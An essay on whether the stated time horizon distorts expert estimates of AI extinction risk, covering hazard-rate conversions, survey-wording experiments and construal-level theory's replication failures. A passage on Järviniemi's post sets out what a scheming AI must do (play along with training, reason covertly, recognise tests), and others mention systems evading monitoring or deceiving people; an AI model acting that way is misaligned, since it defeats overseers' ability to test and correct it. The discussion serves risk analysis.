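# Does the framing of the time horizon distort expert judgments about AI risk?

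## What a time horizon can change in a risk judgment, and what it should

The outcomes that most worry people about artificial intelligence (AI) have never happened, so there are few records to show how dangerous it may become. People ask experts instead, who usually answer with a probability. The most discussed of these is p(doom), the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Any such probability covers a period, called the time horizon, even if nobody states it. Examples are "by 2030", "by 2100" and "within 100 years". Horizon framing is how a question states this period. It covers the period's length, its units, and whether the question gives a date and asks for a probability, or gives a probability and asks for a date.

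Experts should give different answers for different periods, since an event has more chances to happen in a century than in five years. But the choice and wording of the period may also change their answers in ways that the difference between the questions does not justify, which would be a distortion. Detecting one requires some idea of how a change of horizon should affect a judgment.

### Ten percent by when?

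In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance at over 10% "within the next decade". Coxon's period covered about four years and Hubinger's covered ten, though the two phrases sound alike. A week later, Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his estimate as a chance of destruction "by 2030".

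Other estimates circulate without a time period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put Hubinger's estimate beside a 10–20% chance of extinction from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Only Hubinger's came with a date, though Hinton's originally covered the next three decades, according to *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Other estimates run to the end of the century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the 21st century at about 10%. On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, the mean forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March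 2026, and the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three percentage points of that to AI.

Risk estimates also differ in the outcome they cover. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, and there is no standard method for estimating it, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish these endpoints and argue that an extinction probability is not very informative unless its horizon and endpoint are stated. A lower threshold for catastrophe can make the risk over a short horizon look frightening. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late 2025 study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic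 if it caused at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses.

### Putting periods on one scale

Differences in outcome need separate treatment. For differences in period there is a standard tool, the hazard rate: the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose the hazard is the same every year and call it h. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is 1 − h multiplied by itself T times. The cumulative risk, meaning the chance that the event happens at some point in those T years, is whatever remains:

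P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Statisticians often define the hazard as a rate at each instant, as *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) does, and calculate the chance of survival from the total hazard over the period. For yearly risks of around one percent, this gives almost the same numbers as treating the hazard as a yearly probability.

Small yearly risks compound into large ones. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance per year that humanity would go extinct. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at that rate, humanity would have barely a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years.

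The formula can also convert a stated probability into a yearly hazard. A 10% risk over 75 years gives h = 1 − 0.9^(1/75), which is about 0.14% a year, or 1.4% a decade. A 10% risk over one decade gives about 1.05% a year, and if that hazard continued for the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, the total risk would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or 54%. Two experts who both say "ten percent" may therefore mean yearly hazards that differ more than sevenfold. The table applies the same arithmetic to the published figures.

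| Estimate | Per year | Per decade | Over 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% in a decade | over 1.05% | over 10% | over 54% |
| Hinton, upper end: 20% in three decades | 0.74% | 7.2% | 42% |
| Hinton, lower end: 10% in three decades | 0.35% | 3.5% | 23% |
| An estimate of 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |
| Metaculus, AI's share: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3% |

Hinton's upper figure is twice Hubinger's minimum as stated, but lower when both are converted to a risk per decade. Shendruk's slip also makes a substantial difference. Ten percent by the end of 2030 would mean about 2.4% a year and 22% over the decade, roughly double Hubinger's stated minimum.

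### Why the hazard may change

The formula doesn't justify correcting an expert's figure, because it assumes that every year is equally dangerous. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a constant hazard to a different subject, the tasks that AI systems attempt, with the rationale that a long task has many steps, any of which can end the attempt. Asteroid strikes fit a constant hazard reasonably well, since the chance of one is much the same each year.

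AI risk may not build up steadily over time. McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as the world remains exposed, and step risks, which spike at a single transition. McAleese counts the creation of superintelligent AI as a step risk. On this view, soon after that transition, either the catastrophe has happened or a system aligned with human aims is powerful enough to prevent other catastrophes. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), an economic modelling paper, also treats transition risk separately from state risk. It discusses the claim that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which civilisation is either stable or gone.

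Suppose, for example, that superintelligence is certain to arrive within 30 years, with an even chance that it arrives in the first ten. Suppose also that its arrival carries a 20% chance of extinction and nothing else carries any. The risk of extinction is then 10% over ten years and 20% over both 30 years and a century. Starting from the same 10%, the constant-hazard formula gives 54% by 2100. An expert who believes these assumptions and gives the same probability for 30 and 100 years is not making a mistake. But someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish them from horizon insensitivity, which is giving nearly the same probability for a short period and a much longer one without a reason to.

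Actual forecasts also spread risk unevenly over time, though less dramatically. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, put the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards.

Those experts do not necessarily expect the danger to fade. Imagine a panel in which half the members believe in a constant hazard of 3% a year and the other half in 0.1%. Averaged, their answers imply a risk of 13.6% in the first decade, but only 4.7% in the seventh for a world that has survived the first six. The implied risk falls, even though nobody on the panel expects a decline, because the worlds that survive for long are mostly the safe ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises this problem about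 AI systems' success on long tasks, where analysts had read a falling hazard into pooled results, and traces the general point to demographic work of 1979. The problem matters in practice because people convert forecasts into yearly risks and build on the results. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) turns tournament forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 into an added yearly risk, which is the key parameter in its model.

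The conversion works best as a check. If someone says 10% for the coming decade and 12% by 2100, the two estimates are consistent only if the person expects the danger to fall steeply after the first ten years, and one can then ask why they expect this.

### Tests that hold for any hazard

However the hazard rises or falls over time, a longer period must never get a lower probability than a shorter one inside it, since every future in which AI causes extinction by 2050 is also one in which it does so by 2100. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses this rule to interpret its own results. In its *FAQ*, the group reasons that someone who gives 5% for the next 100 years presumably gives at least 5% for all time.

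The probabilities of separate periods must also add up to that of the whole. If the chance of extinction is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, the chance that it comes between 2051 and 2100 has to be 5%. Unless the question is worded carefully, a respondent may read "between 2051 and 2100" as "supposing we get to 2051", and then the right answer is 5 in 95, or 5.3%. The difference is trivial at these levels, but with 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, the two readings give 25% and 50%. Adding the probabilities also works only for an event that can happen just once. Large AI accidents could recur, so their probabilities add up only if the question is about the first accident.

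Finally, an expert's answers must agree across equivalent formats. "Within ten years" and "by the same date in 2036" cover the same period if the speaker is talking in 2026. The same rule applies, less obviously, to two common survey formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents are given a year and estimate the probability that the event happens by then. In the fixed-probabilities format, they are given a probability and estimate the year. Anyone who answers 10% for 2050 in the first format should answer 2050 in the second when asked for the year by which the probability reaches 10%. AI Impacts acknowledges that AI researchers' forecasts often fail to match across framings.

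These requirements are easy to meet. A person who answers zero to every question meets the first two, and a set of coherent answers can still all be wrong.

### Probability, importance and choice

Changing the time horizon can affect how likely an event seems, how much it seems to matter, and what people decide to do about it. A reason that justifies one of these effects often doesn't justify another.

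Probability estimates can differ between horizons, most plainly because there is more time for the event to happen over a longer one, but also because the later years are more uncertain. Someone who is nearly sure that the AI systems of 2027 cannot cause extinction may lack that confidence about those of 2080, and can reasonably give a less extreme probability as well as a wider range. How easily a person can picture the year 2080 should not affect the estimate unless it reflects something about the risk itself.

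How much an outcome matters depends partly on values. Economists and policymakers may choose a discount rate, which gives an outcome less weight the later it comes. Any such rate should apply to the outcome's value, not its probability. If an expert lowers the probability of a catastrophe in 2090 because later outcomes matter less, anyone who then discounts that estimate will apply the discount twice.

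The choice of what to do also depends on how much anyone can do now. McAleese notes that safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to prove useful if powerful AI arrives soon, so two researchers might agree on the total risk and still sensibly pick different projects. The size of the risk doesn't settle the choice by itself. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers is very unsure how large the risk is, but accepts that cutting it by 0.1% would be worth the effort because the expected number of lives saved exceeds eight million.

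A time horizon can mislead people about how much something matters and what to do about it, even when every probability in the argument is correct. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) gives an example from Bostrom, who imagined humanity lasting another billion years, with 10^16 lives to come, and calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom's arithmetic is correct, but the reduction is in cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which makes an enormous task look small. Thorstad asks what it requires in each century. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting ten million centuries, humanity needs a risk per century of less than about two in a million, whereas many of the writers in this debate put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. People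 alive today can do something about the nearer centuries but perhaps very little about the remote ones.

### Experiments that vary the wording

Researchers test whether wording matters with split-sample experiments, in which random groups get different wordings of the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible. Asking the same people both versions is a poor test, because they may remember their first answer and make the second agree with it.

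AI Impacts varied the wording of a question about extinction risk in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One group gave the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another answered the same question with the words "within the next 100 years" added, and a third answered a version about humans' inability to control advanced AI. The medians were all 5% or 10%, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that the finding is robust. That seems fair for the claim that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% risk. The similar medians are much weaker evidence that researchers took the horizon into account. Respondents could have given similar answers because they overlooked the added words, or because they think the danger will be over within a century.

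If two groups of experts see equivalent wordings, any systematic gap between their answers shows that something has gone wrong. If the wordings cover periods of different lengths, some gap is expected, and only a lower risk estimate for the longer period is a clear contradiction. Calling the gap too small or too large requires an argument about how the hazard changes over time.

Even when two wordings clearly produce inconsistent answers, the inconsistency doesn't show which answer is better. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from a different prompt. Perhaps the lightning example pulled the estimates too low, or perhaps percentages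 had kept the others too high, since few people think to type 0.0001%. AI Impacts treats whether the lower numbers are more reliable as a separate question. Answering it takes evidence from outside the comparison, such as how accurate each wording's answers are on shorter-range questions whose outcomes are already known.

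## Construal-level theory and what it predicts about distant risks

A split-sample experiment can show that a change of wording changes experts' answers, but not why. When the wording changes the time horizon, the best-known explanation is construal-level theory, which psychologists developed to explain everyday plans and choices. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones, even when they have the same information about both. If so, an expert who answers for 2100 may be thinking more abstractly than one who answers for 2030, as well as considering a longer period.

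### From distance to abstraction

A construal is the way a person represents something in the mind. Low-level construals are concrete and full of incidental detail, while high-level construals keep only the few general features that convey the gist. For a student deciding whether to go to a guest lecture, the topic and the speaker are high-level features, and the room and the hour are low-level ones. Trope and Liberman, in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), give two ways to tell them apart. First, changing a high-level feature changes the event more, as a new speaker changes the lecture more than a new room does. Second, low-level features matter only if the high-level ones do. The student cares where the lecture is only if the topic is interesting, but cares about the topic wherever it is.

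If the lecture is next year instead of tomorrow, then according to the theory, the student thinks less about the room and the hour but still thinks about the topic. Desirability, the value of the end result, therefore matters more to the decision, and feasibility, how easy or hard it is to get there, matters less. Liberman and Trope tested this distinction in a 1998 paper on near and distant decisions. Values also gain weight relative to circumstances. A student who prizes learning for its own sake may sign up for next year's lecture for that reason alone, while the decision to attend one tomorrow may depend on the weather.

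Construal-level theory differs from temporal discounting, which can only reduce the weight of a later outcome. Trope and Liberman argue that distance can make an option more or less attractive, because it moves the overall judgment toward the value of the option's high-level features. A fascinating lecture at seven in the morning looks better a year ahead than a day ahead, while a dull one at a convenient hour looks worse.

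According to the theory, this happens because abstract features change less over distance. Someone who plans to contact a friend next month will probably still want to when the time comes, but a plan to send an email can fail because there is no internet connection that day. The general goal is therefore more useful to keep in mind for distant events. People also tend to lack details about distant events, and can usually put off thinking about them. Trope and Liberman argue that people come to associate distance with abstraction and then overgeneralise. The theory therefore predicts that students will neglect the room for next year's lecture even if they know which room it is and are sure it won't change.

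That overgeneralised habit is the part that could distort a judgment. Trope and Liberman call their account of its origin speculative, and the habit itself is now in doubt. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated the 1998 work in many laboratories (*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, 2026), and FORRT's register of replications lists the attempt as failed.

The theory describes four kinds of psychological distance: time, space, social distance and hypotheticality, which is how unlikely or imaginary an event seems. Wakslak, Trope and colleagues (2006), in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely*, treat low probability as a form of distance. For an expert who thinks human extinction in 2100 is unlikely, the event is therefore distant in both time and hypotheticality.

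The theory also covers predictions. People may be more confident about next year than about tomorrow, even though they know less about it, if they leave out details that often lower confidence. *Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) reports this pattern among people predicting whether psychology experiments would support the theories they tested.

### Hanson's near and far

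Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, turned the theory into a general criticism of how people think about the future. In the blog post *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (2008), he sorts habits of thought into two clusters, near and far. Near thinking deals with the here and now, oneself and one's friends, concrete detail, and safe, feasible acts. Far thinking deals with other times and places, strangers and hypothetical global events, and comes with confident predictions, polarised evaluations and symbolic concerns. Each item in a cluster tends to bring the others to mind.

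Hanson objects that reality mostly doesn't come in these bundles. A distant event can be local and messy, and people in a distant century may care mainly about small daily pleasures. Hanson argues that people in far mode instead see history as a march toward a global conflict with a united, alien "them" who oppose their deepest values, and that they back overconfident, infeasible plans to resist. Hanson adds that this bias doesn't make the picture false.

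Later posts develop the point about confidence. In *Far is Overconfident*, Hanson reasons that the world is usually more complicated than anyone's mental model of it, so dropping detail makes the error worse. In *We Add Near, Average Far* (2012), Hanson suggests that people thinking in far mode average the evidence when they should add it up, so adding several weak clues to one strong argument makes the case seem weaker. Futurists who repeat one clear idea would then get the most attention, while the most accurate ones probably use hundreds of clues. *Near-Far Summary* credits far thinking with flexibility, perspective and self-control, but Hanson also considers far minds "more deluded and hypocritical".

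The experiments that Trope and Liberman describe mostly compare tomorrow, or the same week, with a date months or a year away, and they concern things like lectures, camping trips and radios. Hanson extends the findings well beyond this, to centuries and whole civilisations, largely by argument.

### Near and far thinking about AI

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, applies the idea to AI researchers' forecasts. Researchers commonly said that human-level AI was 40 or 50 years away. Hanson doubted this estimate because their answers changed with the question. When a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs, the answers were about twice as many years away, even though computers that can do nearly everything more cheaply than people should soon replace them.

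Hanson's explanation was that a question about AI in general puts researchers in far mode, where they consult a simple theory and forget the messy difficulties. People who ask themselves whether they will have a happy marriage say "sure", but when they ask whether their present relationship will get through next week, they think of everything they have to work out. Hanson preferred to ask researchers how far their own subfield had come in 20 years, since they know its unsolved problems well. Partly for this reason, he forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away.

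The example is weaker evidence for a time-horizon effect than it may appear. Both survey questions were broad and concerned events decades off, so the theory has to explain why one felt nearer or more concrete than the other. Hanson's contrast is between broad and narrow subjects. He acknowledged that the question about subfields is a good guide only while research conditions stay much the same. AI has since advanced much faster than a forecast of a century or more would suggest.

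In *Near-mode thinking on AI* (2024), Olli Järviniemi describes moving from far to near thinking. Järviniemi had been confident that scheming was the default outcome and the main source of existential risk from AI. Scheming means an AI plays along with its training and tests until it is in a position to take over. Järviniemi then began working on problems such as exactly which tests to run on GPT-5, a future OpenAI model at the time, to see whether it was capable of scheming.

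That work involved spelling out what a scheming model has to do. In the textbook version, the model must understand that people wrote its prompts and know that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must do much of this reasoning whatever the input, never do it openly, and recognize every attempt to convince it that the tests are over. After going through these requirements, Järviniemi judged the earlier confidence excessive.

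The same change of habit made AI progress look faster to Järviniemi, who had thought a prediction market too optimistic when it gave AI a 25% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Then Google DeepMind's system came within a point of gold in 2024, and the market jumped to 70%. Järviniemi attributes the misjudgment to a vague belief that the contest needed "Real Intelligence", when the useful question was what methods DeepMind would try and how well they would work. This is one person's report, and Järviniemi also took up new work and saw new results during that period, so we can't tell how much the style of thinking contributed.

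### Predictions for AI risk

Trope and Liberman's papers do not address AI risk, so any predictions about it have to come from their general theory. A complication for all of these predictions is that the theory concerns how far away an event seems, whereas "by 2100" describes a period that starts today. An expert answering for 2100 may be picturing a catastrophe in 2029. A cleaner test would fix the date of the event. Researchers could describe the same AI system to two randomly assigned groups of experts, telling one group that a company will release it in 2028 and the other that the company will release it in 2060.

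Construal-level theory most directly predicts that experts will reason more abstractly about a later date. They might discuss particular safeguards and methods of attack when asked about 2028, but the general nature of superintelligence when asked about 2060. Researchers could test this by collecting experts' written reasons and having people who don't know the date rate how abstract those reasons are.

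Experts should also give practical obstacles less weight when judging risk in 2060. This could raise or lower their estimates, because both a takeover and efforts to prevent one face obstacles. An expert may forget that a hostile system needs hardware and a way around monitoring, or that safety rules need somebody to enforce them. If the descriptions also varied in how hard the steps to catastrophe were, estimates should change considerably for 2028 and less for 2060.

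Trope and Liberman apply the same reasoning to gambles, where the prize determines a bet's desirability and the probability of winning determines its feasibility. Expected value gives the two equal weight, but the theory predicts that people choosing among distant bets will look mostly at the prize. For risks, this suggests that when a catastrophe is distant, its priority will depend more on its scale and less on its probability. Researchers could test this by asking experts to divide a budget between two disasters with the same expected toll, such as a 10% chance of a million deaths and a 0.1% chance of 100 million. The larger, less likely disaster should receive a greater share when both are further away. The original gambles involved winnings, so applying the idea to losses is a further assumption.

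The theory also predicts that values influence judgments about distant risks more than judgments about near ones. If experts' general attitudes to technology predicted their estimates better for 2060 than for 2028, that would support the theory. Hanson's claim that far thinking polarises evaluations is less certain. The review *Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes* describes some findings in which abstraction polarises moral and political judgments and others that suggest the opposite. A test of Hanson's claim would have to compare the spread of estimates for near and distant dates, because experts can move apart without changing the average.

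The theory could also account for horizon insensitivity. Trope and Liberman suggest that felt distance may grow with the logarithm of actual distance. The step from five to ten years away would then feel as large as the step from 50 to 100, and an extra decade on a long horizon would add little felt distance. Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2012) give an example with money, in which a person may take $5 now over $10 tomorrow, yet wait the extra day for $10 when both payments are a year away. To test this on AI risk, one group could estimate the probability of extinction by 2090, another the probability by 2100, and a third the probability of extinction between those dates. If the third group gives 2% but the first two give identical answers, the first two groups probably overlooked the extra decade rather than judging it safe.

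### Less real or more certain

On whether distance raises or lowers the estimated probability of a catastrophe, the theory points both ways.

A distant date could make a catastrophe seem less likely. People who think of an event as distant in one respect tend to think of it as distant in others, and construal-level theory treats improbability as a kind of distance. Trope and Liberman also describe experiments in which people judged events less likely after exercises that encouraged abstract thinking. An expert picturing 2060 would then give a lower probability than one picturing a nearer year. Many scholars similarly argue that climate change fails to prompt action because it feels remote, but *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025) notes little evidence that making it feel closer is enough by itself to change that.

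Abstraction could instead make a simple theory seem more certain. Someone who believes that any sufficiently capable AI will seize power should then be more confident of this for 2060 than for 2028, and give a higher estimate of the risk. But greater confidence should lower the estimate of someone who believes that people always learn to control their technology.

Because the theory allows both mechanisms, almost any change in the average would fit it. To test it usefully, researchers would have to record each expert's general view before mentioning a date. If distance makes catastrophe seem less real, believers and sceptics should both lower their estimates. If it makes simple stories seem more certain, believers should raise their estimates and sceptics should lower theirs. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of each, and asking about a later date raises the believers' estimates from 30%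 to 36% and lowers the sceptics' from 8% to 2%. The average is 19% either way, so a survey that reported only averages would show no effect of distance even though everyone's answer had changed.

### When abstraction is a mistake

Even if distance makes experts think abstractly, we need a further argument to call this a bias. Hanson offers one in *Beware Far Values*. He argues that people balance values and practical constraints about right in small choices, such as what to have for lunch, but give values much more weight in distant matters. He sees no good reason why values should matter more there, and concludes that people overrate them in far thinking.

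The premise that people balance small choices well is doubtful. One reader replied that if they did, there would be fewer addicts. Trope and Liberman don't treat near thinking as the standard either. They argue that the same habit that makes people neglect the details of distant events can make them neglect the main point of near ones.

Experts also have a good reason to rely on general considerations about the distant future, because nobody knows details such as which companies will lead in 2090 or how their systems will work. Abstraction is well suited to reasoning from things likely to remain true, such as the difficulty of controlling a system more capable than its makers. Experts would be mistaken to ignore details that are available, or to be as confident as if the missing ones didn't matter.

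Either side of the AI debate can accuse the other of far thinking. Hanson's sketch of a global struggle against a united alien enemy resembles many stories of AI takeover, so a sceptic can easily dismiss those stories as far thinking. But in the AI Impacts interview Hanson argued for long timelines partly because the current AI boom looked like earlier ones, and reliance on trends is on Hanson's own list of far habits. One commenter on Järviniemi's post made the opposite complaint, "Too near!", and expected much larger risks soon after GPT-5 and GPT-6, from systems that understand their own situation and can deceive people about their aims. The details of current models are more useful for such a forecast the more closely later systems resemble them, and construal-level theory has no bearing on how close that resemblance will be.

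## Experiments testing whether distance makes thinking abstract

Every prediction about AI risk from construal-level theory assumes that a later date makes people think more abstractly. Psychologists have tested this assumption on everyday activities, where it is much easier to measure. The early experiments were small and found a large effect of distance. The biggest experiment so far, from 2026, found an effect of time less than a tenth as large as the original.

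### Tomorrow and next year

In the first study of Liberman and Trope's 1998 paper, 32 people imagined doing 19 ordinary activities, such as painting a room or brushing their teeth. Some imagined doing them tomorrow and the others next year. For each activity, they chose between a concrete description of how it is done and an abstract description of why. Locking a door, for instance, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The items came from the Behavior Identification Form, the most common measure of abstraction in this field. Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions.

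Psychologists usually express such a difference as d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals in the same group vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Calderon and colleagues calculated a d of 0.92 from the paper's statistics. With a gap of that size, a random person from the next-year group would have a more abstract score than a random person from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the date made no difference.

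But the experiment included only 32 people, too few to distinguish a small effect from a very large one. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

### Adding up the published studies

Hundreds of experiments followed. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) combined 267 of them in two meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to precise ones. The first covered 125 studies of whether distance changes how abstractly people think. The average effect was 0.475 on a scale almost identical to d. The second covered 179 studies of the effects that abstraction should have under the theory, such as changes in people's evaluations, predictions and behaviour, and the average was 0.526.

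Several patterns in the data looked reassuring. Independent laboratories found an average direct effect of 0.482, close to the 0.469 found by researchers who had trained with Liberman or Trope. The effects had not shrunk over the years, and they seemed about equally large for distance in time, space, social closeness and likelihood.

None of this rules out publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. The typical experiment on the direct effect had 70 participants. With 35 in each group, a result is statistically significant only if the observed d is about 0.48 or more. If journals mostly publish significant results, the average published effect will be large even when the true effect is tiny. Results from independent laboratories don't solve this problem, because journals select them in the same way.

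Soderberg and colleagues checked for signs that studies with weak effects had gone unpublished. Small studies give more scattered results than large ones, but if all of them are published, their results should scatter evenly around the average. Here there were too few small studies with weak effects. A standard correction estimated that 39 studies were missing, added them back, and lowered the direct effect from 0.475 to 0.299. Soderberg and colleagues suspected that this correction was too large, because the studies may have differed for legitimate reasons and imprecise measures of abstraction would have made the effect look smaller than it was. They kept 0.475 as their best estimate.

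Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024, but their corrected estimate of the direct effect was near zero, according to Calderon and colleagues. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should have produced, even if the theory were right.

Their technique, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, averages over several statistical models, some of which assume no effect. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the blog Replication Index, objects that the technique can pull an estimate toward zero twice, once through its starting assumptions about how big an effect is likely to be and again through the weight it gives to the no-effect models. An estimate near zero is therefore not proof that the effect is zero. The blog is itself critical of the theory, and an earlier post is titled *Construal Level Theory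 is Bullshit* (2022).

The same published studies yield a medium effect, a fairly small one or none, depending on how the analyst corrects for unpublished studies. Only new data could settle which estimate is right.

### Seventy-eight laboratories

Calderon and colleagues collected those data between July 2023 and October 2024. Before they began, reviewers assessed the plan and the team registered the code for its main analyses. In 27 countries and regions, 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people. Each person took part in one of four experiments, which each covered a different kind of psychological distance.

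If anything, the choice of studies to repeat favoured the theory. The team left out experiments that had already failed to replicate and those whose original results had not matched predictions. On Liberman's advice, they also left out perceptual tests, such as identifying objects from fragments of a picture. To test distance in time, they chose the 1998 study because it was so influential, and they followed its materials closely.

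The time experiment had 2,941 participants. Those who imagined doing the activities tomorrow chose an average of 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19, and those who imagined doing them next year chose 9.41. The effect size was d = 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.16. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is about a third of one description. An effect as large as the original would have produced a difference of three to four descriptions. A random person from the next-year group would have a more abstract score than a random person from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time.

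| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | Original d | Replication d (95% interval) | After adjusting for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.12 |
| Space | A home near one's own city; near a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 |
| Social | A similar person; a dissimilar person | None | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 0.006 |
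| Likelihood | A 95% chance; a 5% chance | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 |

The last column deals with a flaw that a reviewer noticed in the questionnaire, which is that the abstract descriptions tend to be more pleasant. "Securing the house" sounds better than "putting a key in the lock", and people may choose it for that reason. When Calderon and colleagues had other people rate the descriptions, they rated the abstract ones clearly more pleasant. In the social experiment, this accounted for the whole result, because participants chose kinder descriptions for people who resembled them. In the time experiment, the flaw had hidden part of the effect. For a pair of equally pleasant descriptions, the estimate rises to 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.19. This is firmer evidence that time has some effect, but the estimate is only about an eighth of the original figure.

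The effect also varied across activities. Five of the 19 showed a clear shift toward abstraction, five showed a clear shift the other way, and nine showed no clear shift. If people generally thought more abstractly about later events, the results should have been more uniform.

The likelihood experiment matters almost as much for AI risk as the one on time, since many experts consider an AI catastrophe both distant and improbable. Participants imagined that a friend would need help moving house if a job application succeeded. One group read that the friend had a 95% chance of getting the job, and the other read 5%. The two groups described the tasks involved almost identically. Some of the same researchers had earlier replicated the 2006 work of Wakslak and colleagues on improbable events, and that replication had not supported the theory either.

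If an effect of 0.08 is about right, most of the earlier experiments had almost no chance of detecting it. Calderon and colleagues calculate that a two-group experiment would need 4,927 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, whereas the typical earlier study had about a 5% chance. When a 70-person study did detect it, it would have overstated the effect at least sixfold.

A separate project, the *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), repeated 20 published experiments on the theory, chosen at random. The samples were 2.5 times the original size, with 6,513 people in all. Nineteen of the experiments failed to replicate, and the average effect was below r = 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2. Small effects are still possible, but these results make it much less likely that the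 multi-lab project happened to pick the one weak study in a strong literature.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory responded in a 2026 commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They cite other evidence for the theory, including recent large preregistered studies, and blame the failure on how the project was run. Some of their complaints are much stronger than others, and the project's own data are relevant to most of them.

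The defenders first object that many participants were not paying attention. At the end of the time experiment, 632 people (21.5%) could not pick the date they had been imagining from six options. Excluding them leaves d at 0.08, but the interval then extends just below zero. Some inattentive people will have guessed correctly and stayed in the sample. If everyone who failed was guessing among the six options, about 26% of the sample was guessing in total. If the date had no effect on those people, its effect on everyone else would have been about 0.11. For inattention to reduce a true effect of 0.92 to 0.08, more than 90% of participants would have had to ignore the date, even though it appeared in the wording of every item.

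The objections about language are harder to settle. The defenders say that some translations lost the original meaning and that some participants were not native speakers of the language they were reading. The laboratories used 15 languages, and independent translators checked each version by translating it back into English. If bad translations had hidden a large effect, laboratories that used the English text should have found it, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied by language or country. This doesn't fully answer the point about native speakers, because the background questions covered nationality but not first language, and a university in an English-speaking country may have many students who grew up speaking another language. Still, these students would make much difference only if they were numerous and badly confused by phrases like "painting a room".

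The defenders also call the manipulations of distance weak or confusing. People did rate next year as much further away than tomorrow (d = 0.98), and laboratories where the distance felt greater did not find more abstraction. But the defenders fairly complain that these ratings did not check the actual manipulation. The raters had taken part in one of the other three experiments and had just read an explanation of what it means for an event to feel close or distant. They rated "something taking place" next year, not the activities themselves. So the ratings show that people can tell the two dates apart when asked, but not that participants had the date in mind as they filled in the form. "Next year" is also a little vague, since in October it can mean a date less than three months away. But almost the same wording produced the large effect in 1998, so if it is too weak to work on 2,941 people,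 the original result becomes harder to explain.

The defenders are right that some manipulations were mixed up with pleasantness, which is what the adjusted figures are for.

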